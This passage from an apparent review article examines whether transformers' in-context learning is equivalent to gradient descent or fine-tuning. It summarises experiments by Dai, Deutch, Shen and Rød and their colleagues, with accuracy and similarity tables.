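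### Similarity to fine-tuning in language models

All of this evidence comes from models trained on artificial data. For pretrained language models, researchers have tested the stronger claim that examples in a prompt have the same effect as fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights).

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) starts from the rearrangement of linear attention described at the beginning. Without the softmax, attending to the examples has the same effect as adding Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ to a weight matrix. Training a linear layer by gradient descent also adds a sum of outer products of error signals and inputs to its weights. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret the values as gradients that the model computes from the examples.

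Like Dherin and colleagues' identity, this algebra does not show that the model learns by gradient descent, because it holds for any values, even those unrelated to an error.

Their experiments are more informative. They used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification datasets. Each model either received up to 32 examples in its prompt or was fine-tuned for one pass over the same examples, in the same order, with updates only to its key and value matrices. For the smaller model, average accuracy was 55% without examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with the examples in the prompt.

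The smaller model, when given examples in the prompt, correctly answered 86% of the questions it had got wrong before fine-tuning but right afterwards. This overlap is less striking than it seems, because a model that is usually right will share many correct answers with any other method. On two of the six datasets, the overlap was lower than the model's overall accuracy with examples.

Dai and colleagues also compared how the two methods changed the attention layers' outputs. The average cosine similarity of the changes was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes.

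Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a fault in this measure. Dai and colleagues scaled every output vector to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples, which can make unrelated changes look similar. For example, let z be the output without examples, and let r and r′ be two changes at right angles to z and to each other, each √3 times as long as z. The new outputs, z + r and z + r′, are then twice as long as z, so after scaling, the measured changes point along r − z and r′ − z. The cosine similarity of r and r′ is 0, but the measured changes both contain −z, so theirs is ¼, higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

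Deutch and colleagues then applied corrected measures to untrained models, which cannot learn in context. The table averages their results over five datasets.

| Model | Similarity of changes in attention outputs | Similarity of changes in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Untrained except for embeddings and layer normalisation | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

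The similarity of the outputs is therefore no evidence that the trained model learned to imitate fine-tuning. The attention scores are less clear, because the trained model has a higher average, but mainly due to two datasets, and the untrained model scores slightly higher on two others.

Another reason to doubt the comparison is that the change in a layer's output during a forward pass depends only on earlier layers, whereas the gradient used in fine-tuning also depends on later ones. Deutch and colleagues designed a version of fine-tuning in which every layer makes its own prediction and learns only from that. Across all six datasets, this raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for the outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for the attention scores, which is still low.

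These results count against the idea that a prompt fine-tunes the language model itself. They do not test von Oswald and colleagues' claim that gradient descent acts on a small model that exists only in the activations.

### The order of the examples

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, base their main argument on the order of the examples in the prompt. If an algorithm always gives the same predictions as in-context learning, it must also respond in the same way when the examples are reordered. Gradient descent on the whole prompt adds up the examples' gradients, so their order makes no difference. Language models are known to be sensitive to the order, so their in-context learning cannot be equivalent to this form of gradient descent.

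The argument is valid, but it excludes closed-form least squares, ridge regression and the Newton-Schulz iteration as well as gradient descent, because they also ignore the order of the examples. Methods that process one example at a time can depend on the order, so Shen and colleagues also tested two such optimisers, SGD and Adam. They gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from AGNews, a set of news articles to sort by topic, in ten different orders. The output probabilities varied much more with in-context learning than after fine-tuning with either optimiser. GPT-J and Qwen-7B gave similar results.

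But fine-tuning ran for up to 200 passes through the examples, and repetition removes the effect of order. In the earlier DeltaNet example, the prediction for (1, 1) after one pass is 3 if that pair comes first and 4 if it comes last. After many passes it is 4 either way. A causal transformer that reads its prompt once would be closer to the single pass. The experiment is therefore good evidence against fine-tuning to convergence as an account of in-context learning, but weak evidence against online gradient descent.

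Shen and colleagues also directly compared the predictions of in-context learning and fine-tuning, on four datasets with one to eight examples. They measured accuracy and how many of the ten most likely next tokens two methods shared. In-context learning shared fewer of these tokens with any form of fine-tuning than with itself when the examples were reordered. It was also usually more accurate than fine-tuning. The next table gives the accuracy of fine-tuning, which can fall below chance because any token in the vocabulary counts as a possible answer.

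| Dataset | 8 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CB (inference) | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| RTE (inference) | 0.36 | 0.65 |

Shen and colleagues report that fine-tuning needed more examples to come close to what in-context learning achieved with a few. They suggest that the model recognises the task and relies on what it has already learned about it, an explanation close to the Bayesian account.

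Shen and colleagues tested gradient descent on a smaller model inside the network by fine-tuning the value matrix of a single layer, and found similar gaps. This is only a rough test, because the examples don't change the value matrix in von Oswald and colleagues' 2022 construction. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all possible sub-models.

Another objection is that the 2022 construction puts η/N in a trained matrix, where η is the learning rate and N is the number of examples. The matrix therefore suits only one prompt length and is undefined when N is zero. A layer that averages over the examples, as softmax attention does, would not need the factor 1/N.

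The language models in these three papers date from 2023 or earlier and have at most about 7 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues found that the gap changed little from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, but that is a narrow range for drawing conclusions about current models.

### Reporting a number that has a meaning

If a model has no identifiable learning rate η, another number can usually still describe its behaviour. Which number is right depends on which description of the model the evidence supports.

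| Description | Number to report | Information needed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Penalty λ | Scale of the loss and the inputs |
| Iteration across layers | Number of iterations | Algorithm, starting matrix and its scale |
| Older examples count less | Forget factor γ | Whether the penalty also fades |
| Selection among known tasks | Weight of evidence per example, in log-odds | The tasks under consideration |
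| Mixture of memorising and generalising | Weight p of the memorising predictor | Training checkpoint and set of training tasks |

These numbers can be as ambiguous as a learning rate if the information in the last column is missing. But each describes something an observer can check. The penalty determines how far a few examples move the prediction, and the forget factor determines how long an old task keeps interfering with a new one.

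In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) studied such interference in small transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions. Their test prompts switched from one kind of function to the other, with up to 20 examples of each, although no training prompt contained a switch. More linear examples before the switch worsened predictions for the quadratic function, while more quadratic examples after it improved them, with diminishing returns. Models trained first on linear and then on quadratic functions recovered fastest on the quadratic ones.

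Rød and colleagues treat the transformer as a learned optimiser, but their results don't depend on that description. Suppose the model weighs two hypotheses, that the function is linear or that it is quadratic, and each example adds 2 to the log-odds of its own kind. Without forgetting, it would take ten quadratic examples to cancel ten linear ones, and 20 to cancel 20. With a forget factor of 0.9 applied to the accumulated evidence, it would take about five to cancel ten and six to cancel 20. The forget factor could therefore be estimated from how this recovery time grows with the number of earlier examples, without assuming a learning rate.
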